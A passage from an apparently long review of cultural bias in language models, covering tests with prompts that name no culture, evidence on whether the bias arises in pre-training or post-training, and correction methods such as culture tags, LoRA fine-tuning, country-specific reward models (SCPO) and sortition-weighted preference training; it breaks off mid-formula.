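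The size of the gap is doubtful. The survey baseline scores Japan considerably higher than the United States on individualism (4.07 against 3.52), so it may not measure individualism well. The two judges also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

### Language skill and cultural fit

If a model's cultural leaning came mainly from poor command of a language, it should weaken as the model's language skills improve. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked the model to imagine a survey of ten random people on a topic and write their replies, rather than give its own opinion. The prompt didn't name a country. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for or against. If seven of the ten imagined people were in favour, the model scored 70% on that topic. The researchers compared these scores with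 the shares of real people in favour.

In Google's Gemma models, better language skills went with a better match to local opinion in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship, and in Dutch the match got worse as language skills improved. Each family had only three models, so a single unusual one could change the pattern. Rystrøm and colleagues added the Allen Institute's OLMo models in the published version of the study and found no consistent relationship there either.

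Bias toward American opinion also varied by language. Five of the six Gemma and OpenAI models matched American opinion better than local opinion when answering in Dutch, three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

A model's consistency in answering predicted its cultural fit better than its language skills did. This is partly statistical, because answers that change from one attempt to the next cannot match any population closely. A low score may therefore reflect noise as well as foreign values. Even the best match was weak, with a correlation of about 0.4. These results give developers no reason to assume that a model fluent in Dutch will reflect Dutch opinion.

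### Prompts that leave the culture open

The remaining tests use questions that have a different good answer in each culture, and record which culture's answer the model gives. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) adapts 304 questions from BLEnD by removing the country names. Each question has four options, each from a different culture, and the full set covers 12 cultures. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options are eggs (labelled as American), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (Britain).

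The researchers corrected for how often each culture appeared among the options and averaged the results over six models. British answers received 18.2% of the choices and American answers 17.0%. Together they received about 35%, compared with the 17% that two cultures would receive under equal treatment. Ethiopian and northern Nigerian answers received 3% each.

When Arora and colleagues gave the user's location in the prompt and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models picked the option from that location's culture 50% to 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But they followed the request more reliably for well-represented cultures, so the gap between them and the least represented cultures widened in all six models. Adding a fact about each option without naming a location hardly changed the choices. The researchers take this as a sign of a deeply rooted preference, but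 the facts gave the models no reason to favour a different option.

A model's choice may not reflect the culture named on the label. People eat eggs in most countries, and many people in Britain eat porridge, so a model that picks eggs may be choosing the most widespread food rather than the American one. All the questions were also in English, so a model could reasonably guess that the user was British or American. DiSCo therefore shows a strong tilt in what models choose for English speakers who give no location, but it cannot show how much of that tilt is a cultural preference.

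A test can also show a leaning only toward cultures on its list. Japan is not among DiSCo's 12, but when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked models to pick any place in the world, most models chose Japan most often, excluding countries where people speak the prompt's language. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also used prompts that named no culture. It matched each answer to the most similar culture, which was the United States for 33% of answers and Britain for 27%.

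Other measures give less support to the idea that models default to American culture. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) counted how often a model changed its answer after the user mentioned their country. Few changes would suggest that the model had already been assuming that country. The United States was never the closest culture to any model's default, and for two models it was the most distant, although the margins of error were wide. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the meaning of models' answers about abstract concepts. When no culture was named, answers about time were closer to the American ones than to those for India or Brazil, but answers about success were closer to the Japanese ones.

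The results of these tests need not contradict each other. A model may pick toast from a list of breakfasts, name Japan when it has to choose an interesting place, and draw on several cultures when it writes about success. A developer with users in Dhaka could learn little from these three answers about the model's wedding advice. Bangladesh is not on DiSCo's list, so the developer would have to write new questions and ask people in Dhaka which answers suit them.

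## Origin: does the bias come from pre-training or from post-training?

A test can show that a chatbot assumes a wedding is American, but not which stage of training caused the assumption. The stage matters because a developer can rewrite the example answers used in post-training fairly cheaply, while changing the pre-training corpus means retraining the model from scratch.

### The inheritance view

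For years most researchers assumed that models inherit their biases from web text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace this view to a 2017 study by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which showed that models learn gender and racial associations from regularities in text. Later work linked models' political leanings to those of their training text. The view is still common. Arora and colleagues attribute their six models' preference for British and American answers to an imbalance in training data, although they tested only chat models.

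The argument that the bias comes from pre-training has three premises: web text over-represents some cultures, base models learn this skew, and post-training leaves it in place. Page counts and studies of word statistics support the first two. But agreement among six chat models is not evidence for the third, because the models could agree either because they were trained on similar web pages or because their developers used similar example answers in post-training. Researchers have to compare models before and after post-training to distinguish these explanations.

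### Before and after

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, using nine versions of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured how closely each version's probabilities for the options in 245 opinion questions matched the answers people had given in each of seven countries. The table shows how much better Llama 2 matched Americans than people elsewhere.

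| Compared with | Base model (points) | Chat model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model matched Nigerians slightly better than Americans, and the chat model did the reverse. The other models followed similar trends, but the comparisons with Germany and Australia hardly changed. The shifts consistently favour the United States, though they are small and survey answers are noisy.

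The same study had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a party game. Post-training improved results for American, Indian and Nigerian English, but most for American English, so the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. However, the base models guessed only 5% to 8% of the words, which is too few for a 17-point gap to appear, whatever they had learned about dialects. Most comparisons between base and chat models have this problem.

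Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models from six developers. The tuned versions gave the American answer more often in other languages, but were more even-handed between countries that share a language. The researchers call this a "cultural alignment tax". Longer answers might explain part of both results, because a chat model that lists several countries' drinking ages is more likely to include both the American and the Honduran one.

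### The turn to Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and told models to choose which place to answer about. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 questions. About two thirds of the answers concerned a country where the prompt's language is official. Among the remaining answers, Japan was the most common country for five models and the United States for two, and they tied for one.

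The paper's title calls the models "obsessed" with Japan, which is too strong. Outside Japanese prompts, Japan came up about 13,000 times in some 243,000 answers. The counting rule also lowers the American count by removing American answers to English prompts. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan and the United States each led in 11, although Japan had more mentions in total. But Japan was also mentioned more often than the United States in English, 2,893 times to 2,028, so the preference is not just a product of the rule.

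To find out when it arises, the researchers put the English questions to the base and chat versions of eight open models. These are the averages per model:

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Evenness of mentions (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

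Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training concentrates answers on Japan and the United States. Their data support this much better for Japan, because mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in only four. Chat models also answer more of the questions, which can itself raise these counts. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, but mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26. The preference for Japan can also predate post-training, since the base version of Llama 3.1 70B already named Japan more than any other country.

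The Allen Institute's OLMo models allow a finer comparison, because the institute releases a version from after each stage.

| Model | Country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
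| Olmo 3 7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, which shifted OLMo 2 7B toward the United States and Olmo 3 7B toward Japan. How often a place appears in the prompts does not explain the shift toward Japan, because the Culture Funnel audit found that India was the most common place in Dolci, the instruction set for Olmo 3. The audit did not tag the example answers, which another model had largely written, so Japan may be more common there.

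The researchers also gave the base models a different prompt, with worked examples of how to choose a country, and discarded any reply that repeated an example country. When they gave three OLMo chat models the same prompt, the leaning towards Japan and the United States largely remained, so the wording of the prompt is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Seven developers and 79 disputes

Bladon and Bent tested whether post-training makes models favour particular countries in international disputes. In one of their 79 scenarios, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model must answer A or B to say which of the two named countries acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and positions, and also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should choose the other country when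 asked who acted less justifiably. The researchers kept the 31 scenarios in which answers usually reversed in this way.

The score is

log P(China) − log P(other country),

averaged over scenarios and opponents. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. These are the English results for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
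| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen moved from near neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models, from Google, Meta and the French company Mistral, moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families, all but Yi, therefore moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region.

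If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷, or 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for ruling out chance. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives 0.032, but without GLM it gives about 0.07. GLM is a doubtful case because its base model has much stronger country preferences than the other six, and Bladon and Bent suspect that the base model's training already included instruction data.

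The evidence for Qwen alone is much stronger, although the practical effect of the bias is less clear. When the model explained its reasoning before answering, its written choices were almost evenly divided, averaging +0.03 on a scale where +1 means always choosing China. A user would therefore have seen little sign of a pro-China bias. The model tended to pick whichever country was option B, and only the probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, at +0.84.

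Another test gave a different result for Qwen. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) showed models two national accounts of historical events. On disputes between the United States and China, a larger Qwen 2.5 model chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%, and most often called both equally correct. These percentages represent only 13 and 9 answers, since the test covered 14 events, three times each. Russia's GigaChat chose the American account over the Soviet one in 64% of cases, so a model doesn't always side with its developer's country.

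### What a neutral base model can hide

A base model may score near zero because it has no preference, or because the test fails to elicit one. Mistral's base model, an extreme case, gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.0004, so its score reflects a tiny fraction of its possible responses. The other six base models nearly always answered with one of the letters, which shows that they could follow the format, but not that their answers depended on the content of the dispute.

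Post-training can also turn a weak preference into a strong one just by making the model's most likely answer even more likely. This sharpening cannot reverse a preference. Suppose a base model favours one country over another 55% to 45%. If training raises those odds to the tenth power, the split becomes 88% to 12%, even if the post-training data contains nothing about either country.

The direction of each shift therefore helps test whether post-training merely sharpens a lean the base model already had. Sharpening could explain the results for the three Western models and Yi, whose base models all leaned slightly against China and leaned further that way after post-training. It does not easily explain Qwen's score of +2.91 after post-training, because the base score was only +0.04 even at the top of its margin of error and would have had to grow about seventyfold. Sharpening also has difficulty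 explaining Olmo 3, whose base model named the United States five times as often as Japan before fine-tuning reversed the order. The Olmo 3 evidence is weaker, however, because the base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions.

Research on flattery shows that a base model could have a hidden preference. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how often a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, changes a model's reply. In four of five families, hints changed the base model's reply no more than 4% as often as the chat version's. Yet the researchers found a trace of the tendency inside base models, clearest when the hint resembled an instruction. The fifth family, Qwen, was the exception. Earlier Qwen chat models had filtered some of its base model's pre-training data and written some of it.

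*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models for bias towards or against politicians, countries and companies. It found more bias in base models than in instruction-tuned ones (0.432 against 0.346), with similar patterns in both. The paper also gives those two numbers for differences between languages, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

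A preference that post-training creates can still depend on what the model learned earlier. When Bladon and Bent repeated their test with invented countries, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. No training example could have described these countries, so Qwen must have learned which names sound Chinese, most likely from ordinary text. Post-training then changed how it treated countries with such names.

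### Which part of post-training

Bladon and Bent's experiment cannot support their title's claim that "the humans" are to blame. The difference between a base and a chat model combines the effects of everything the developer did in between: human labels, answers written by other models, safety training and company policy. Bladon and Bent say that they cannot separate these steps, or tell a deliberate aim from a side effect. Qwen's preference could come from annotators' opinions, rules about sensitive subjects, or synthetic answers.

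In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating a cause. They fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two instruction datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions about contested topics. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat made neutral answers 38 percentage points more common, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca instead made supportive answers 15 points more common and barely changed the share of neutral ones.

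The models copied the stance of their examples. Among the items that touched on such topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions about immigration. Both contain answers written by OpenAI's models, so the immediate source of these stances was another AI system.

Training on preferences usually changed less. In two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's 2022 data, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances, so the choice between them taught the model little about values. This agrees with the finding that annotators seldom see answers with different values. On climate change, however, one training method made supportive answers 27 points more common.

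Bhatia and colleagues then created 9,453 pairs of answers with opposing stances. Direct preference optimization on these pairs raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points when the data favoured support. Reinforcement learning with a reward model barely changed it, probably because of the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. Preference data can therefore change a model's values, but whether it does depends on the answers it contains and on the training method.

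Stereotypes, by contrast, seem to change little during post-training. Yahia and colleagues found that the smallest OLMo 2 model preferred the stereotyped sentence 59.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after preference training and 59.4% after the final stage. Rates for most kinds of stereotype also hardly changed. The preference had grown fastest early in pre-training.

### What reward models inherit

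*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence that the bias comes from pre-training. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on preferences. If the existing model already favours certain values, the reward model may keep them.

The researchers had ten leading reward models score a long list of possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores for two groups of words that psychologists use to describe values. *Agency* words concern individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while *communion* words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. One developer had used the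 same preference data to train a reward model from each base model. The Llama version's top answers were variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version's were variations of "Love".

Llama-based reward models favour agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten highest-scoring words still included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. A preference for agency could affect a wedding plan, for example by favouring the couple's wishes over their families' expectations, but nobody has tested this.

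To compare the underlying language models, Christian and colleagues turned the mathematics of reward training around. Ordinarily, a developer has a model and a reward, and training produces a new model. Given the old model π₁ and the new one π₂, the same equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and c(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt. This *implicit reward* is high for answers that π₂ gives more often than π₁. The two models need not be related. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the formula gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained Llama that way.

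Used directly, the formula picks out nonsense. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4. The logarithm of the ratio is about 1.4. A meaningless string that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million gets 9.2, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p),

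where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. "Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the string almost exactly 0. To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience". The score correctly identified all ten.

In the real comparison between small versions of the two models, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,000 possible answers and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, usually by a wider margin in larger models.

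However, these models were instruction-tuned, so the implicit reward alone does not show that the difference arose in pre-training. A simpler comparison of word probabilities in the base versions of one Llama and one Gemma model showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the difference arose in pre-training, but it comes from only two models.

### How much preference data closes the gap

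Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In other runs, which used from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and roughly 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between it and the others. Another team's reward models kept a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the starting model.

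The researchers trained all their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The values these reward models inherited could therefore include some that Meta, Google or Alibaba added in post-training. The experiment shows that preference data does not easily erase what a model has already learned, but it does not show that the model learned all of it from web text.

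Training a chatbot with a reward model may also fail to pass on the reward model's values. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling, an open reward model, on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the language model trained with Starling did not reproduce that ranking, and its own was much closer to those of other models built on the same base. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the reward had no effect on these opinions because such questions did not come up in training.

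### Whether the two sides conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Those that point to post-training mostly measure cultural defaults and opinions, such as which country a model picks, which side it favors, or what opinions it expresses on immigration. Those that point to pre-training mostly measure associations, such as which words a model links to a group or to "the greatest thing". Post-training can change a model's defaults without changing its associations, for example if the instruction data trains it to describe an American wedding. Some faults, such as the confusion between Arabic place names and ordinary words that CAMeL-2 revealed, have little to do with anyone's preferences.

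This distinction does not resolve every conflict. Reward models' preferences for agency or communion are values, not just associations, and they appear to start in pre-training. Ryan and colleagues' explanation for Starling, that post-training changes the answers its examples cover and the base model determines the rest, may apply more widely. It would fit the immigration results, where the instruction data contained clear stances. It would fit the shift toward Japan only if the example answers mention Japan often, which researchers could check in the open OLMo data.

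### An experiment that would separate them

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a design that could better separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training. The study fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The patterns of bias grouped mainly by base model, not by instruction data. However, these biases were errors of reasoning, not cultural preferences, and the two base models differed in design as well as in training text.

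A cultural version would need base models that differ only in their corpora. Researchers could train one on ordinary web text and one on text balanced between countries, then fine-tune both on wedding answers written in Ohio or in Dhaka. Suppose these were the shares of open wedding prompts that produced an American wedding:

| Pre-training text | Answers from Ohio | Answers from Dhaka |
|---|---|---|
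| Ordinary web | 90% | 30% |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% |

In this invented result, changing the corpus changes the share by 10 points and changing the answers changes it by 60, so the default comes mostly from post-training. If the Dhaka answers instead lowered the share only to 85% on the ordinary corpus, but still to 20% on the balanced one, neither stage alone would be the origin, because the answers would work only where the model had enough local knowledge.

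The researchers would have to repeat each combination with several random seeds, give every model the same prompts, and measure knowledge, associations and defaults separately. To test whether human writers cause the bias, they could also vary who writes the answers (people in each country or an AI model) and whether the writers follow a company's guidelines.

Itzhak and colleagues say that pre-training the same model on different corpora is costly and unrealistic. It is more feasible with small models, and Yahia and colleagues have compared small models trained with and without Reddit text. For the largest commercial models, only the companies that own the base versions and the training data could run the experiment.

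## Correction: changing the data, the reward or the prompt

A developer whose chatbot suggests rehearsal dinners to couples in Dhaka can try several fixes. Adding a country to the prompt costs almost nothing, and fine-tuning a small model can take under fifteen minutes, but pre-training a large model again costs millions of dollars. The right fix also depends on the cause. A prompt cannot supply facts that the model never learned, and training on more text about Bangladesh may not stop a model from answering as if its users were American.

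### Collecting native text and prompts

The direct way to fix a coverage gap is to add more text from people who know the culture. Projects such as Aya collect this text from volunteers, and UPDESH showed that machine-written examples can also help if developers base them on local material.

The content of new training text may matter more than its language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jinnai on Japanese moral norms, in which a model fine-tuned on English text that reflected Japanese norms outperformed one fine-tuned on Japanese text that reflected Western norms. A developer who cannot find enough people to write in Bengali might therefore still benefit from accounts of weddings that Bangladeshis write in English.

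Developers also have to decide which kinds of prompts to collect. Sahu and colleagues surveyed 81 people in several countries about where they wanted chatbots to be more culturally aware. Creative writing, translation and messages ranked highest, and training data for these tasks already has a fair amount of cultural content. But interest was spread more evenly across tasks than the content is. Only 3% of the medical prompts in the pooled datasets had any cultural content, so collecting medical prompts that do could add more than collecting another set of questions about festivals.

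### What each added language costs

Adding a language to a model's training data leaves less of the model's limited capacity for the others. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) called this the "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, the paper that introduced XLM-R. They trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. At first, adding languages improved results for those with little training text, because the model could apply what it had learned from languages with more. But average accuracy on a test of sentence reasoning fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100, and the drop was smaller in larger models.

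*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects with more than 10,000 small models. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages improved performance in low-resource languages as much as enlarging their own data by up to a third. Performance in high-resource languages consistently got worse.

In the later paper *ATLAS* (2025), Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and its amount of training data, to 774 training runs. They estimate that doubling the number of languages without losing quality requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before, because training on one language also improves performance in others. Training compute grows roughly with model size times data, so it about doubles (1.18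 × 1.66 ≈ 1.96).

The penalty for adding languages may be small if every language has enough text. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found no significant penalty in models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters trained on 25 to 400 languages. For a company with a large budget, model capacity is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of text in languages such as Fijian, which a larger model can't fix. These studies measure command of a language, so they don't show how large the penalty for adding a culture would be.

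### Regional models

Some developers build a model for one country or region instead, often by training an existing model further on local text. Bielik, from the Polish open-source group SpeakLeash, is a current example. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared Bielik's 11-billion-parameter version with Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on one World Values Survey question, in which people rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10.

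They asked each model to answer 100 times as each of 63 kinds of people, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They scored the distance between these answers and those of real people in the same group from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance). Poland was not in that wave of the survey, so they used Slovakia in its place.

| Model | Chinese groups | Slovak groups | American groups |
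|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on the country closest to its origin. Bielik matched Slovaks better than Americans, which fits a regional effect, but it matched Chinese people better still. That may be because 52% of Chinese respondents gave the same answer, 1, and a narrow spread of answers is easier to reproduce. Qwen had the worst score in the table on Chinese groups, but it was also by far the smallest model, which could also explain the score.

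*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) compared models built for Indian languages with global ones and found that the Indian models matched Indian values and practices no better. Similarly, AceGPT's Arabic training did not guarantee that its answers would reflect Arab values. A regional model can still be worth building for its command of the language, but a developer in Dhaka cannot assume that a model made for Bengali will default to Bangladeshi values and practices.

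### Training with culture tags

Sahu and colleagues tried to make better use of the cultural content that a dataset already has. They worked with 3.1 million examples, mostly translations of Dolci prompts, of which 15% had cultural content. The method has four steps:

1. Label every prompt with its type of cultural content, subject, task, place and language.
2. Add these tags to the end of the prompt and the start of the answer.
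3. Remove all the tags from half of the prompts, and drop about half of the tags at random from each example.
4. Fine-tune a base model on the result.

Many prompts have no tags, so the model learns to write suitable ones itself before it answers. If asked about a wedding in Dhaka, it might first write a tag for Bangladesh, which makes an answer about Bangladesh more likely.

The experiment used Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. The table compares the base version fine-tuned with and without tags. The last two columns show the finished model, which Cohere had already fine-tuned on a larger mix of data, before and after further training on the cultural prompts alone.

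| Test | Without tags (%) | With tags (%) | Finished model (%) | Finished model plus cultural prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 65.4 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 41.3 | 47.3 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Global-MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 53.5 | 51.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 55.1 |

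Tags raised the score on norms by 8 points and on stereotypes by 6, without lowering the mathematics score. They did not help with everyday facts, as expected, since a tag adds no new information about a culture. Training only on cultural prompts lowered the mathematics score by 5 points and brought almost no gains, so filtering a general dataset is a poor substitute for deliberately collecting cultural data.

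The gains may not come from the culture tags, because the model also received tags for subject, task, place and language, and the experiment did not test each kind separately. The method also partly overlaps with its tests. The instructions for the tagging model included examples from NormAd and BBQ, the two cultural tests on which scores rose, but none from BLEnD, where they fell. The trained model did not receive those examples, but they helped define what counted as culture. On stereotypes, the tagged model was still about 20 points behind the finished one.

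### Fine-tuning for the worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele next tried to correct the largest errors in their survey test. For each model, they picked the five groups it matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, excluding any about religion. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Bielik's training took under 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

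They then repeated the question about God for all 63 groups. A negative number in this table means the model's answers moved closer to those of real people.

| Groups | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other groups in the target country | +6.3% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Groups in the remaining country | +50.2% | −13.5% |

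Bielik improved on all five American targets, but its match with 20 of the 23 Chinese groups got worse. Training seems to have raised its answers for everyone, which suited Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, but not Chinese respondents, most of whom are secular. After training, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all older Chinese people. The average change over all the non-target groups was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the decline for Chinese groups.

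Qwen got worse on four of its five targets. For the oldest Chinese men, its answers put even more weight on God than before. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small or that earlier preference training made it hard to change. Another possibility is that these men gave traditional answers about family and authority, which go together with religion in most of Qwen's training text. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it tested only one question.

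### Choosing examples by their wording

A cheaper approach is to select better examples from existing datasets. Masoud and colleagues found that no measure of a dataset's wording or structure predicted cultural performance in every language, but they also tested whether such measures could help choose individual examples. They ranked a dataset's examples by features such as variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning, then fine-tuned models on top-ranked examples, on bottom-ranked examples, and on a random selection of the same size.

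In 270 comparisons with random selection across Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, the chosen examples did better on most of the cultural tests in 85, did worse in 62 and tied in 123. The clearest success was in Japanese, where examples from the top of one ranking won eight comparisons and lost one. In Arabic, examples from the top of another ranking won nine and lost two, but those from the bottom won eight and lost three. Because opposite choices both beat random selection, the feature used for the ranking is probably not the reason. One selection of Chinese examples produced the largest gain for Llama and the largest loss for Mistral. A developer would therefore have to test any such rule on the model being trained, which removes much of the saving.

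### Reward models for single countries

The methods so far change what a model learns from examples, while others change the reward and so which answers the model learns to give. Oh and colleagues use Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) to train a separate reward model for each country, starting from a general reward model and a set of preferences from that country.

First, SCPO discards most pairs of answers on which the general reward model already agrees with the country's annotators, since these teach it little about the country. It then gives each remaining pair a weight,

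W = min(exp[(r(y₊) − r(y₋)) / β], 1),

where y₊ is the answer the annotator preferred, y₋ is the other answer, r is the general reward model's score, and β controls how sharply the weights fall. With β = 1, a pair counts for 0.61 if the general model scored the preferred answer 0.5 lower than the other, but for only 0.05 if it scored it 3 lower. Mild disagreements with the general model therefore count most.

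Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The figures show how often each reward model picked the answer the participant preferred. OpenAssistant is a small, older reward model, and Tülu 3 is a larger, newer one.

| Method | OpenAssistant, Mexico (%) | OpenAssistant, seven countries (%) | Tülu 3, seven countries (%) |
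|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.6 | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.9 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| SCPO, weighting only | 56.8 | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| SCPO, filtering and weighting | 67.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

SCPO's largest reported gain over ordinary fine-tuning, 7 points, was for Mexico. The average gain was 1.3 points with OpenAssistant and about 0.15 with Tülu 3. Its clearer advantage is that it needs less data, since filtering removed about half of the OpenAssistant pairs. Choosing pairs at random gave worse results, so the selection itself helps.

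SCPO's reward models also remain close to the general OpenAssistant model. On pairs where a country's participants disagreed with the general model, the tuned version matched the participants' preferences only 28.7% of the time, compared with 27.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is partly deliberate, because Oh and colleagues treat strong disagreement as a possible sign of error or extreme views and want to limit its influence. But a strong disagreement could also be the most important difference between a country and the mainstream. If Bangladeshi annotators firmly rejected a wedding plan that the general model scored highly, SCPO would give that judgement very little weight.

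These results come from training and testing on different participants in the same English-language dataset. In a separate test on opinion surveys, SCPO raised the average match with public opinion from 83.0% to 89.7%. That test covered only four countries, all places where SCPO had already done well, and one of them, Australia, did not improve.

### Choosing annotators by lottery

Sortition is the random selection of citizens to serve on a representative panel, such as a citizens' assembly. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied it to the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable preferences. They set quotas to match American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They then used an algorithm to set the odds of drawing each panel of 145 people that met the quotas. The algorithm makes the lowest chance of selection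 for any participant as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, to avoid leaving anyone from a rare group with almost no chance of a seat.

The researchers used this lottery in two ways. One was to draw a single panel and train only on its members' preferences. The other was to keep everyone and weight each person by their chance of selection. On average over many draws, the two have the same training objective:

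E[L_panel] = (1/k) Σ π_i L_i,

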